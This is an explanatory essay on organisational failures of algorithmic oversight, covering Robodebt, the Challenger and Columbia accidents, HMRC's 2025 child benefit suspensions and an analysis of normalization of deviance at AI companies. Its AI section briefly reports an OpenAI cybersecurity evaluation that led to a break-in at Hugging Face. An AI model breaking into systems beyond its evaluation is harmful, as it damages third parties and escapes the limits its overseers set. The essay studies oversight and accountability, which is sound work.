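# Institutional failures of AI oversight in which no individual acts wrongly

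## What it means for an institution to fail when no one did wrong

Organisations that use algorithmic systems sometimes do serious harm although no one in them appears to have done wrong. An algorithmic system is any automated matching, scoring or recognition that feeds into a decision, from a comparison of two databases to machine learning. Public bodies use such systems to stop benefits, raise debts and pick out suspects. In many of these bodies, a person reviews the system's output and may accept, change or reject it. When this arrangement fails, investigators look for the person at fault, and sometimes report finding no one. Philosophers have argued since at least 1980 over whether such a report can be true.

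Suppose a benefits office pays a monthly allowance to families living in the country. A program compares the list of recipients with the national address register and flags every family whose addresses don't match. At first, a clerk phones each flagged family before anyone acts on the flag. The intake manager runs a trial, finds that the calls rarely change the result, and drops them, which is within the manager's authority. The payments team, which has never worked with the register, assumes that a flag means intake has confirmed the family left the country, so it stops the allowance. A third team, which the ministry asked to count savings, counts every stopped payment as one. But the register is months out of date for people who recently moved, and several hundred families who never left the country lose their allowance before anyone in the office finds out.

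The dropped phone call is an instance of process decay, the gradual loss of the checks, knowledge or scrutiny that a procedure needs in order to be safe. (A near relative is the normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way a departure from a safety standard comes to count as normal because nothing bad has followed.)

To say that this office failed although no one in it did wrong is to say that the harm was avoidable, that the organisation fell short of what it owed the families, and that no member of it broke a standard that applied to them. If the harm was unavoidable, the event was only an accident. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society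 absorbs the cost. The harm in the benefits office, by contrast, was avoidable, because a phone call would have kept the payments going.

The third assertion is by far the hardest to establish because it is a negative claim about everyone in the organisation, including people who have since left and people who set its budget. It also depends on which standard the speaker has in mind.

### Five standards for individuals

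A person can be cleared or condemned by at least five standards, and they do not move together.

- *Crime.* A prosecutor has to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually including what the accused knew or intended.
- *Corruption.* Definitions differ between countries. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) lists four types in *What is corrupt conduct?* (2024): breach of public trust, abuse of office, misuse of official information, and conduct that adversely affects an official's honest or impartial work. A bribe is not necessary. An official who uses a power for an improper purpose breaches public trust even without gaining anything, according to the NACC's *Types of corrupt conduct*.
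- *Breach of a professional code.* An employer or a professional body decides, and the penalties concern the job: a reprimand, a fine, a demotion, dismissal. Codes generally reach carelessness as well as dishonesty.
- *Negligence.* The person owed others a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Sincerity is no defence.
- *Moral blame.* For the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, people are responsible for an outcome so far as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.

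A finding of maladministration fits none of the five. The Inspector of the NACC uses a definition that covers unreasonable acts and acts arising from mistake, as well as corrupt and unlawful conduct. An ombudsman could therefore find maladministration in the benefits office as a whole without deciding whether anyone in it deserved blame.

The case of Kathryn Campbell shows how far the standards for judging an official's conduct can diverge. She headed the department that ran Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Statement by the Australian Public Service Commissioner* announced that she had breached the public service code 12 times. One finding was that she had restarted a method of calculation when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the resulting debts were potentially inaccurate.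 The words "ought to have known" describe carelessness and require no proof of what she actually knew. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The two findings are compatible. But *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, published by Information Age, reported that Campbell and three others "were cleared of wrongdoing", which goes well beyond what the NACC had decided.

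Mark Withnell, a manager in the same department, had the opposite outcome. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that he deliberately misled officials of another department, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. The NACC added that his "moral culpability may be lessened" by the circumstances. It did not refer him for prosecution because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

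### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) gave the moral side of the subject its best-known name, the problem of many hands. The problem is that it is difficult to hold anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little. In the benefits office, the intake manager, the payments team and the analysts each caused only part of the families' loss.

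Thompson defends personal responsibility in such cases. He rejects both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively, and instead examines the excuses that officials offer. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because, if it excused one official, it would excuse each of the others in turn, until no one was left. "I had no choice" is rarely literally true. It usually means that the choices were few and unpleasant, so we have to establish which ones were open. Ignorance excuses an official only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and Thompson's test for this is demanding. An executive cannot plead ignorance of a particular mistake if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

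On that test, the intake manager may be responsible, even without having known that the register was slow to update when people moved house. Registers go out of date, and anyone who removes the only contact with the family can ask what the payments team will do with a flag. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. There may be no single person responsible for hundreds of families losing their allowance, but there probably is one responsible for the office's decision to stop phoning before anyone had tested the register.

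Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has given every individual their proper share of blame, the shares can add up to far less than the harm. That leaves a weaker version of the claim, in which people did commit faults, but ones too small to account for what happened. This version is easier to defend than the claim that everyone was blameless, and it is easy to confuse the two.

Braham and van Hees (2009) are more sceptical still. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they reply to Thompson and to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a group can be a responsible agent when none of its members is responsible. They write that such conclusions are "too quick" and arise mainly from a faulty method of analysing joint action. Their objection puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that no individual was at fault.

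Matthias reached a similar-looking conclusion by starting from the machine. He argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. If the machine works as specified, the operator is responsible for what it does; otherwise the maker is. A learning machine changes its own rules after delivery, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behavior, and neither has enough control to be blamed fairly. The result is a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to be answerable for a harm although no person meets the conditions for blame. In one of his examples, a learning elevator strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the manufacturer can point out that the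 elevator had altered its own parameters since installation.

Matthias acknowledges the objection that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without adequate warnings, since the decision to sell is an ordinary human act. He answers that there may have been no safer kind to choose. Later writers disagree about how serious the responsibility gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think it cannot be closed, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that philosophers have also come to use the term for cases where a group is responsible for an outcome but no individual member is, whether or not a machine is involved.

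### The person nearest the machine

Inquiries can also go wrong by finding a culprit too readily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest an automated system who takes the blame for its failure, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Her example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The press blamed the control-room operators, although their panel gave no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that attention stopped with them and did not reach the designers, managers and regulators who had set the conditions in which they worked. An inquiry could easily blame a payments clerk in the benefits office in the same way.

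Reviewers are exposed to this because human review is less reliable than an organisation chart suggests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a clerk might stop a family's allowance because the screen shows a flag, despite having the family's recent letter on file. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a measure from earlier work, which counts how often people who first judged a case correctly switch to the system's wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their work, so it does not excuse every reviewer. But when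 most people would make the same error in the reviewer's position, the stronger complaint is against whoever relied on the review as the safeguard.

Even a reviewer with no such bias can fail because they have too much to review. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that reviewers can understand what they approve as long as a system generates decisions no faster than a person can properly verify them. Once the system exceeds that rate by a large enough factor, approval continues only as a formality. The paper defines a responsibility vacuum as a decision that has taken effect although no one had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. If a proper check of one flagged family takes ten minutes, a clerk with a seven-hour day can do 42. With 840 flags a day, each family gets 30 seconds. Actual reviews can be even shorter. Stanford Law School's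 *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites reports that doctors at the American insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

Romanchuk and Bondar write about software that AI agents produce, and they derive their result from assumptions rather than measurements. They stress that the failure they describe needs no broken procedure and no individual lapse. That seems right for the reviewer but is less clear for everyone else, because two of their assumptions are that the organisation favours speed over depth and that nobody is responsible for the decisions as a batch. Managers choose these conditions, or at least could change them.

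### Data matching and machine learning

Several of the best-documented failures involved no machine learning. The British child benefit suspensions of 2025 came from data matching, and Robodebt relied on averaging people's incomes. They are relevant to AI oversight because people have much the same roles in both. A system produces outputs in bulk, a person is supposed to check them, and other people act on the results. Elish treats automation as a matter of degree, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything alone. The evidence on automation bias also predates current AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people using conventional automation in aviation and monitoring tasks missed problems that the system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice.

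Matthias's argument is harder to apply here. He observes that a rule-based system holds its knowledge in explicit form, where people can inspect and correct it. An agency that matches two databases therefore cannot claim that nobody could have predicted the result. Any responsibility gap in such a case comes from how the work was divided. Machine learning can add unpredictability, but it doesn't remove that cause.

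### Blameless, concealed or unproven

From the outside, a blameless failure can look exactly like one in which someone concealed wrongdoing or one in which fault is hard to prove. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office had emailed the intake manager to warn that the register ran late. If the manager read the email and did nothing, the manager was probably negligent, and the claim that no one did wrong is false. If the manager also withheld the email from an auditor, the office will seem blameless only until someone finds the message. If investigators have the email but cannot show that anyone opened it, nobody will be convicted, but the lack of a conviction is little evidence about whether anybody was at fault.

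Wrongdoing can be both concealed and hard to prove, and it may go unpunished even after an investigation exposes it. The NACC found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in Australia's social services department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, in part by leaving a piece of legal advice out of a response. But it concluded that without her admissions to the NACC, which are inadmissible at a criminal trial, a jury could not exclude an innocent explanation. Monash Lens's *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that such commissions can compel people to answer incriminating questions, but in return prosecutors may not use the answers against them.

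Individuals may have acted wrongly even if no one was in charge. AAP's *Robodebt officials lost their way and broke the rules* summarises the public service inquiry as finding that no single person was accountable for the scheme and that many individuals had failed.

Some inquiries choose not to blame individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 stated that assigning individual blame was not its aim, so its silence about individuals is no evidence that they met their standards. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson objects that omitting individual blame weakened the commission's recommendations, because reformers could not tell which failures came from the structure and which from the people in it.

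## The Challenger launch and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its two booster rockets had failed on an unusually cold morning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident criticised managers at both organisations for accepting a growing danger. Diane Vaughan spent almost ten years studying the same evidence and concluded that the managers had followed the rules and made a mistake.

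### How seal damage became an accepted risk

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised Thiokol's work. Neither organisation expected any hot gas to touch the rings.

In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. When it opened, the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered. Marshall did not accept that the backup ring was unreliable until December 1982. NASA required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement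 in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

By then the rings had begun to show damage. These were the main incidents before Challenger:

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Managers accepted that some erosion might recur |
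| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Soot past the primary ring in two field joints; heat damage to a backup ring | Managers called the risk acceptable |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A primary nozzle ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its backup lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for the next six flights |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Soot past the primary ring in two field joints | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |

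The decision after 41-B became the basis for the later ones. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a primary ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held the full pressure. The margin was about 5 percent, and the calculation assumed that the ring had sealed.

One of NASA's safety checks was making the damage more common. Technicians tested the joints for leaks by forcing air between the two rings, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded them. During a launch, hot gas then shot through the holes in narrow jets. Only one of the first nine flights had trouble in a field joint, but more than half of the flights did after technicians raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. Thiokol and NASA knew of this side effect but kept the higher pressure because a weaker test could miss a bad seal.

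After mission 51-C, the coldest launch up to that point, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made gas more likely to get past the primary O-ring. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the time Thiokol's 18-page analysis reached NASA's top-level review, it had become a single chart that left out temperature and justified the risk partly by "redundancy". Marshall had officially stopped relying on that redundancy two years earlier.

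The damage to the nozzle joint on 51-B was almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which obliged reviewers to address the problem before every flight. He waived it each time because he attributed the damage to a ring that could never have sealed, which the lower-pressure leak test used on that joint had missed. At the hearings, the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to him that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, the one for the field joints was suspect too.

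Thiokol's bench tests that year gave another reason to doubt the seals. At 100°F a ring kept contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in a memo that a similar failure in a field joint could cost lives. Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seals. In the meantime, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the shuttle was safe to fly.

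### The teleconference of 27 January

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah raised the alarm, and at 8:45 that evening they began a conference call with managers and engineers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff.

Boisjoly argued that cold rubber is harder and slower to move, so the primary ring might not close the gap in time. He compared it to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. If the primary ring sealed late, the joint might already have opened too far for the backup to work. His best evidence was flight 51-C, after which he had seen jet-black soot between the rings. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were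 at 53°F or warmer.

Marshall's managers disputed the evidence. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past the seals on 61-A, at 75°F. Mulloy thought the data did not change the existing case for flying, and cited two tests in which a ring had worked at 30°F. He also objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, because it might delay the shuttle until April. The previous 24 flights had had no such limit. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

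Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one answered.

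Lund's testimony to the Presidential Commission explains much of the reversal. Marshall had always made Thiokol demonstrate that the boosters were ready. But that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol could not do.

The participants also overlooked a pattern in their own data. They looked only at flights with damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious trend. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged field joints, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The contrast would have been less striking to people who were also watching the nozzle joints, since most of the warm flights of 1985 had nozzle joint damage.

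Shortly before midnight Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the argument about the seals. Aldrich testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters.

### Vaughan's explanation

A natural suspicion is that managers under schedule pressure weighed the danger and took a chance. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model: people break rules when they expect the gain to outweigh any penalty. She suspected much the same at first. "This appeared to be a typical case of misconduct," she says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

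In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she changed her mind when she compared three of the most controversial decisions with NASA's written procedures and found that all three complied. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review, but the Commission had treated Mulloy's waivers as a way of ignoring the launch constraint. Commissioners were also shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found that the same words appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA had decided before the first flight that engineers must identify the remaining risks and judge whether to accept them.

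She explains the history of the seals by a sequence of decisions that recurred from flight to flight. It can be set out in four steps, with 41-B as the example:

1. *Signal.* Inspectors find damage that the design did not predict, such as the charred ring from 41-B.
2. *Review.* Engineers look for the cause and work out how much worse the damage could get. They arrive at 0.090 inches, and a test ring survives 0.095.
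3. *Acceptance.* Engineers and managers agree that the risk is acceptable, and senior reviewers approve the next flight.
4. *New baseline.* The shuttle returns safely. From then on, engineers compare damage with the 0.090-inch limit and no longer with the original expectation of none.

The chart used to justify flying after 51-C cited the decision made after 41-B. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards because it had got away with it last time. Vaughan replies that the engineers had tests and calculations behind each step. The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time. Undamaged flights followed damaged ones, the cold before 51-C seemed unlikely to recur, and by late 1985 damage was so frequent that it looked routine.

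Production pressure kept the sequence going. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves. Vaughan argues that this pressure shaped what both engineers and managers regarded as sensible, before anyone consciously traded safety against the schedule. A manager on the booster project told her that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. A failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster, while eroded O-rings had cost NASA very little.

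Structural secrecy kept outsiders from interrupting the normalization of deviance. Vaughan uses the term for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep information from people who need it, without anyone hiding it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers depended on what each group told them about its own parts. By the final review, a day of argument at the lowest level had been condensed to two pages and ten minutes. Information was also lost while Thiokol's line was on mute during the teleconference. People at the other sites could not tell that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and those engineers didn't know that people elsewhere were expecting a cancellation.

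Vaughan judges the launch decision a "mistake, not misconduct". The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves prepared the earlier assessments that accepted the damage, which is her most telling evidence against a simple story of good engineers and bad managers. She also found the hearings biased, because fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference and the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

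### Whether individuals were still at fault

Vaughan makes a strong case that nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but people can be negligent while following every rule. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission thought managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had a related objection to Vaughan's account, telling her "You make us sound like puppets" after reading the manuscript.

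Even the claim that everyone followed the rules is open to dispute. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA required Marshall to tell Aldrich's office about launch constraints, and Marshall did not. Aldrich testified that Marshall was also required to report critical problems generally. Mulloy answered that no launch limit had been broken and that the seals were a matter for his own level of management. But on the evening of the teleconference, Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had suggested that they alert Aldrich, and Reinartz acknowledged that he had decided not to. Because a colleague with the same information saw the need to pass it on before the accident, the criticism is hard to dismiss as hindsight.

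Vaughan reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting further damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe. If that is right, the managers were no worse at predicting the outcome than most of the people who had advised them. Still, even without foreseeing an explosion, a reasonable manager would have opposed the launch knowing that the specialists had advised against it, that they had no flight experience below 53°F, and that the backup ring was unreliable. Lund himself said that he should have noticed the reversal in the burden of proof.

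Challenger therefore supports only part of the claim that no one did wrong. The evidence of deliberate wrongdoing is weak, but several managers probably took less care than they should have. Their failures on one evening also explain only part of the accident, because they relied on a case for flying that engineers and managers had built together over several years.

### Practical drift and the loss of Columbia

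Safety practices can also decay without anyone formally approving the change. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and scholar of organisations, attributes the accident to "practical drift", his term for the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedures require.

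Planners write rules for situations in which units depend closely on each other. Most of the time the units don't, so each adapts the rules to its own work and nothing goes wrong. The helicopter crews had come to use a radio frequency and identification code different from the ones the fighter pilots expected in that area. When the units did depend on each other, each assumed that the others were still following the original rules. The payments team in the imaginary benefits office made the same kind of assumption about intake's phone calls. This kind of drift leaves fewer records than the O-ring decisions did, because nobody has to sign anything.

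NASA lost a second shuttle on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people. A few days later the program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and dismissed it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." Like O-ring erosion, foam debris had a long history, and Vaughan describes NASA as gradually coming to accept both in the same way.

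The official inquiry into the Columbia accident concluded that NASA's culture and structure had contributed as much as the foam, and that the pattern behind Challenger had returned. This is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it seems, because Vaughan testified to the inquiry, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. But the history of the foam is evidence that doesn't depend on her involvement. Other people held the key posts by 2003, so the pattern's return is hard to explain if the trouble in 1986 came only from the managers of the time.

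### Applying the theory to AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building the most advanced AI are prone to the same drift. They draw on Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and identify four mechanisms:

- *Production pressure.* Companies race one another, and the United States races China, so people who want to delay a release have to justify the delay.
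- *False assurance from prior success.* Companies treat good test scores and earlier releases without a disaster as evidence that the next and more capable system is safe.
- *Structural secrecy.* Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, and their findings may not reach those people or may carry no authority. Several researchers have resigned and publicly complained that products took priority over safety.
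- *Erosion of independent oversight.* Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. The paper compares this to the 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf.

They propose remedies including independent safety functions and no-fault incident reporting, but concede that they have no "smoking gun". The resignations and repeated changes to safety policies are consistent with normalization, but also with companies learning as they go. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented the failures thoroughly, so the cases cannot show how often organisations with these features avoid disaster. AI failures are also harder to measure than O-ring erosion.

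The O-ring history suggests what better evidence would look like. NASA and Thiokol began with a clear expectation that hot gas would not reach the rings. Gas then reached them on known dates, reviews accepted these departures, and later decisions relied on those reviews. The equivalent at an AI company might be a written limit on a dangerous capability, a test result above the limit, and a decision to release the system anyway. One such release would be a lapse, but it would become normalization if the company approved later systems on the grounds that they were no worse than the one it had already accepted.

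Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing normalization from learning by looking at when companies revise their safety policies. A company that is learning should change them in response to new safety information, while one that is normalizing risk should loosen them in response to competitors. This test would be useful, but NASA might have passed it, because its engineers accepted more damage after laboratory results, including a later one in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing. Their response to 51-B was more revealing, since the damage far exceeded their prediction and they explained it as a special case. The corresponding question for an AI company is whether it reconsiders its safety case after a system does something the case had ruled out, or finds a reason to leave it unchanged.

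An incident in July 2026 may eventually provide such evidence. A cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If California proves this, it will have shown that OpenAI took too little care. To show normalization as well, it would need evidence that people at OpenAI had noticed earlier warnings, reviewed them, judged them tolerable, and relied on that judgment when they approved further evaluations. If they received warnings and never reviewed them, negligence would be the simpler explanation.

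## The British child benefit suspensions of 2025

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped the Child Benefit of 23,794 families because flight records suggested that they had left the country. About three in five of them were entitled to the money. Normalization of deviance explains little of what happened, because HMRC gave up an important safeguard at a single workshop in May 2025, whereas NASA took years to accept damaged seals. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

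### From a flight record to a suspended payment

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so HMRC relies on families to report when they move abroad, and some don't. In 2021 HMRC began discussing with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, whether travel records could identify those families.

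The algorithmic system that resulted was plain data matching:

1. HMRC sends the Home Office the names, birth dates and addresses of claimants.
2. The Home Office compares them with the passenger details that airlines must supply before international flights. It returns everyone who seems to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.
3. HMRC removes some matches, such as claimants who have died or who work abroad for the British state.
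4. For each remaining match, a member of staff suspends the payment and writes to the claimant, who has a month to prove that they live in the UK.
5. HMRC reviews the evidence and restores or ends the benefit. It also ends the benefit of anyone who does not reply.

The Home Office had warned HMRC that it could use travel data to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived. Because airlines send the details before departure, the data include people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and people who changed their business plans without cancelling the outward flight. In the matched data, they appeared to have left and never come back.

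The data also covered only flights, so anyone who flew out and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear to be still away. Families in Northern Ireland were especially exposed because they could fly out of Belfast, fly home to Dublin and drive across the land border, which left a British record of their departure but not of their return.

In the 2024 pilot, experienced compliance officers guarded against these errors by looking up each match in Pay As You Earn, the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If a British employer was still paying the claimant during or after the supposed absence, the officer usually dropped the case without contacting the family. This payroll check required judgement, because officers had to allow for gaps in pay, workplace pensions, employers based abroad and company directors. It could not help parents who were self-employed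 or had no job.

### Why the pilot counted as a success

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. The payroll check removed 527 of them (12%) and other checks removed 79. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants. It later judged 2,245 of them ineligible and 1,411 (39%) eligible.

By HMRC's own measures, this was a very good result. Of the enquiries, 61% ended in a finding of ineligibility, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments and that the whole exercise would save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 minimum the government normally expects. It also saw the high success rate as support for suspending payments immediately.

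None of these measures included the cost to an eligible family. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children loses £44.95 for each week of suspension. In its equality assessment, HMRC acknowledged that the exercise would catch some eligible claimants, but described the effect as a "small additional administrational burden". HMRC considered the exercise better than asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility periodically. In making that comparison, it overlooked the income lost during a suspension, which reconfirmation need not cause because HMRC could send everyone a form without stopping their payments.

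Some officials saw the pressure on families as useful. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that, in an internal document, they defended suspending payments first partly because it had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us".

The 61% may also be somewhat too high. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so its count of ineligible claimants could include eligible families who missed the letter.

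### What changed before the rollout

The Treasury paid for a much larger operation. Fifteen investigators had run the pilot, and HMRC was to recruit 180 more staff for its work on fraud and error in Child Benefit and childcare support, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, an older benefit that was closing, but when they were not available in time, it used temporary staff.

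In May 2025 operations staff, analysts and policy staff held a workshop on how to run the rollout. They decided that the payroll check was too complicated for inexperienced staff to carry out at the start, and moved it to the end of the enquiry. But HMRC suspended payments at the beginning, so an employed parent would now lose the money before the check could help.

The workshop also approved a longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. During the pilot, HMRC had found it needed more information from families with rights under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU. It then sent the longer letter to everyone who had flown to the area, whatever their nationality. The new letter had 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. Nobody tested it or consulted HMRC's customer service specialists. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office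 how many families received it but believes most did.

The search period also changed without anyone at HMRC deciding to change it. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the data for the rollout went back five years. The share of claimants that the Home Office flagged stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice the change until after the rollout had begun. The longer period made HMRC more likely to suspend benefit for a child who had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

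No single official had the job of catching these problems. HMRC had not appointed a senior responsible owner, the civil service's term for the person answerable for a project, and no internal committee had to approve the move from pilot to routine work. HMRC's internal auditors concluded in December 2025 that staff had made key decisions at too low a level and without a formal risk assessment.

A board outside HMRC reviewed the exercise. The Debt and Fraud Information Sharing Review Board, which the Cabinet Office and the Treasury chair jointly, advises on whether departments may share data to fight fraud. HMRC presented the pilot's results to the board in April 2025 and asked in June to make the arrangement permanent. By then the workshop had changed the process that produced those results. HMRC did not tell the board about the change before receiving final approval in July.

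No rule required HMRC to tell the board about the payroll check, which HMRC regarded as an internal matter. The board's remit covered the legality, proportionality and security of the data sharing. This is an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear of major changes between a pilot and a rollout, and it has since begun asking departments to declare them once a year.

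HMRC says it did not automate the decision to suspend, so human review formally remained in place throughout. But the staff who suspended payments no longer saw the payroll record, which was the best evidence against a misleading flight record.

### How enquiries outran the warning signal

HMRC started slowly and then accelerated. The National Audit Office published weekly figures, of which these are a selection:

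| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls as a share of active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10% |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13% |
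| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16% |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19% |

HMRC increased the pace fivefold in the week of 15 September. Claimants had a month to reply, so only about 1,000 had reached their deadline by then, and HMRC had little evidence of how the new process was affecting people.

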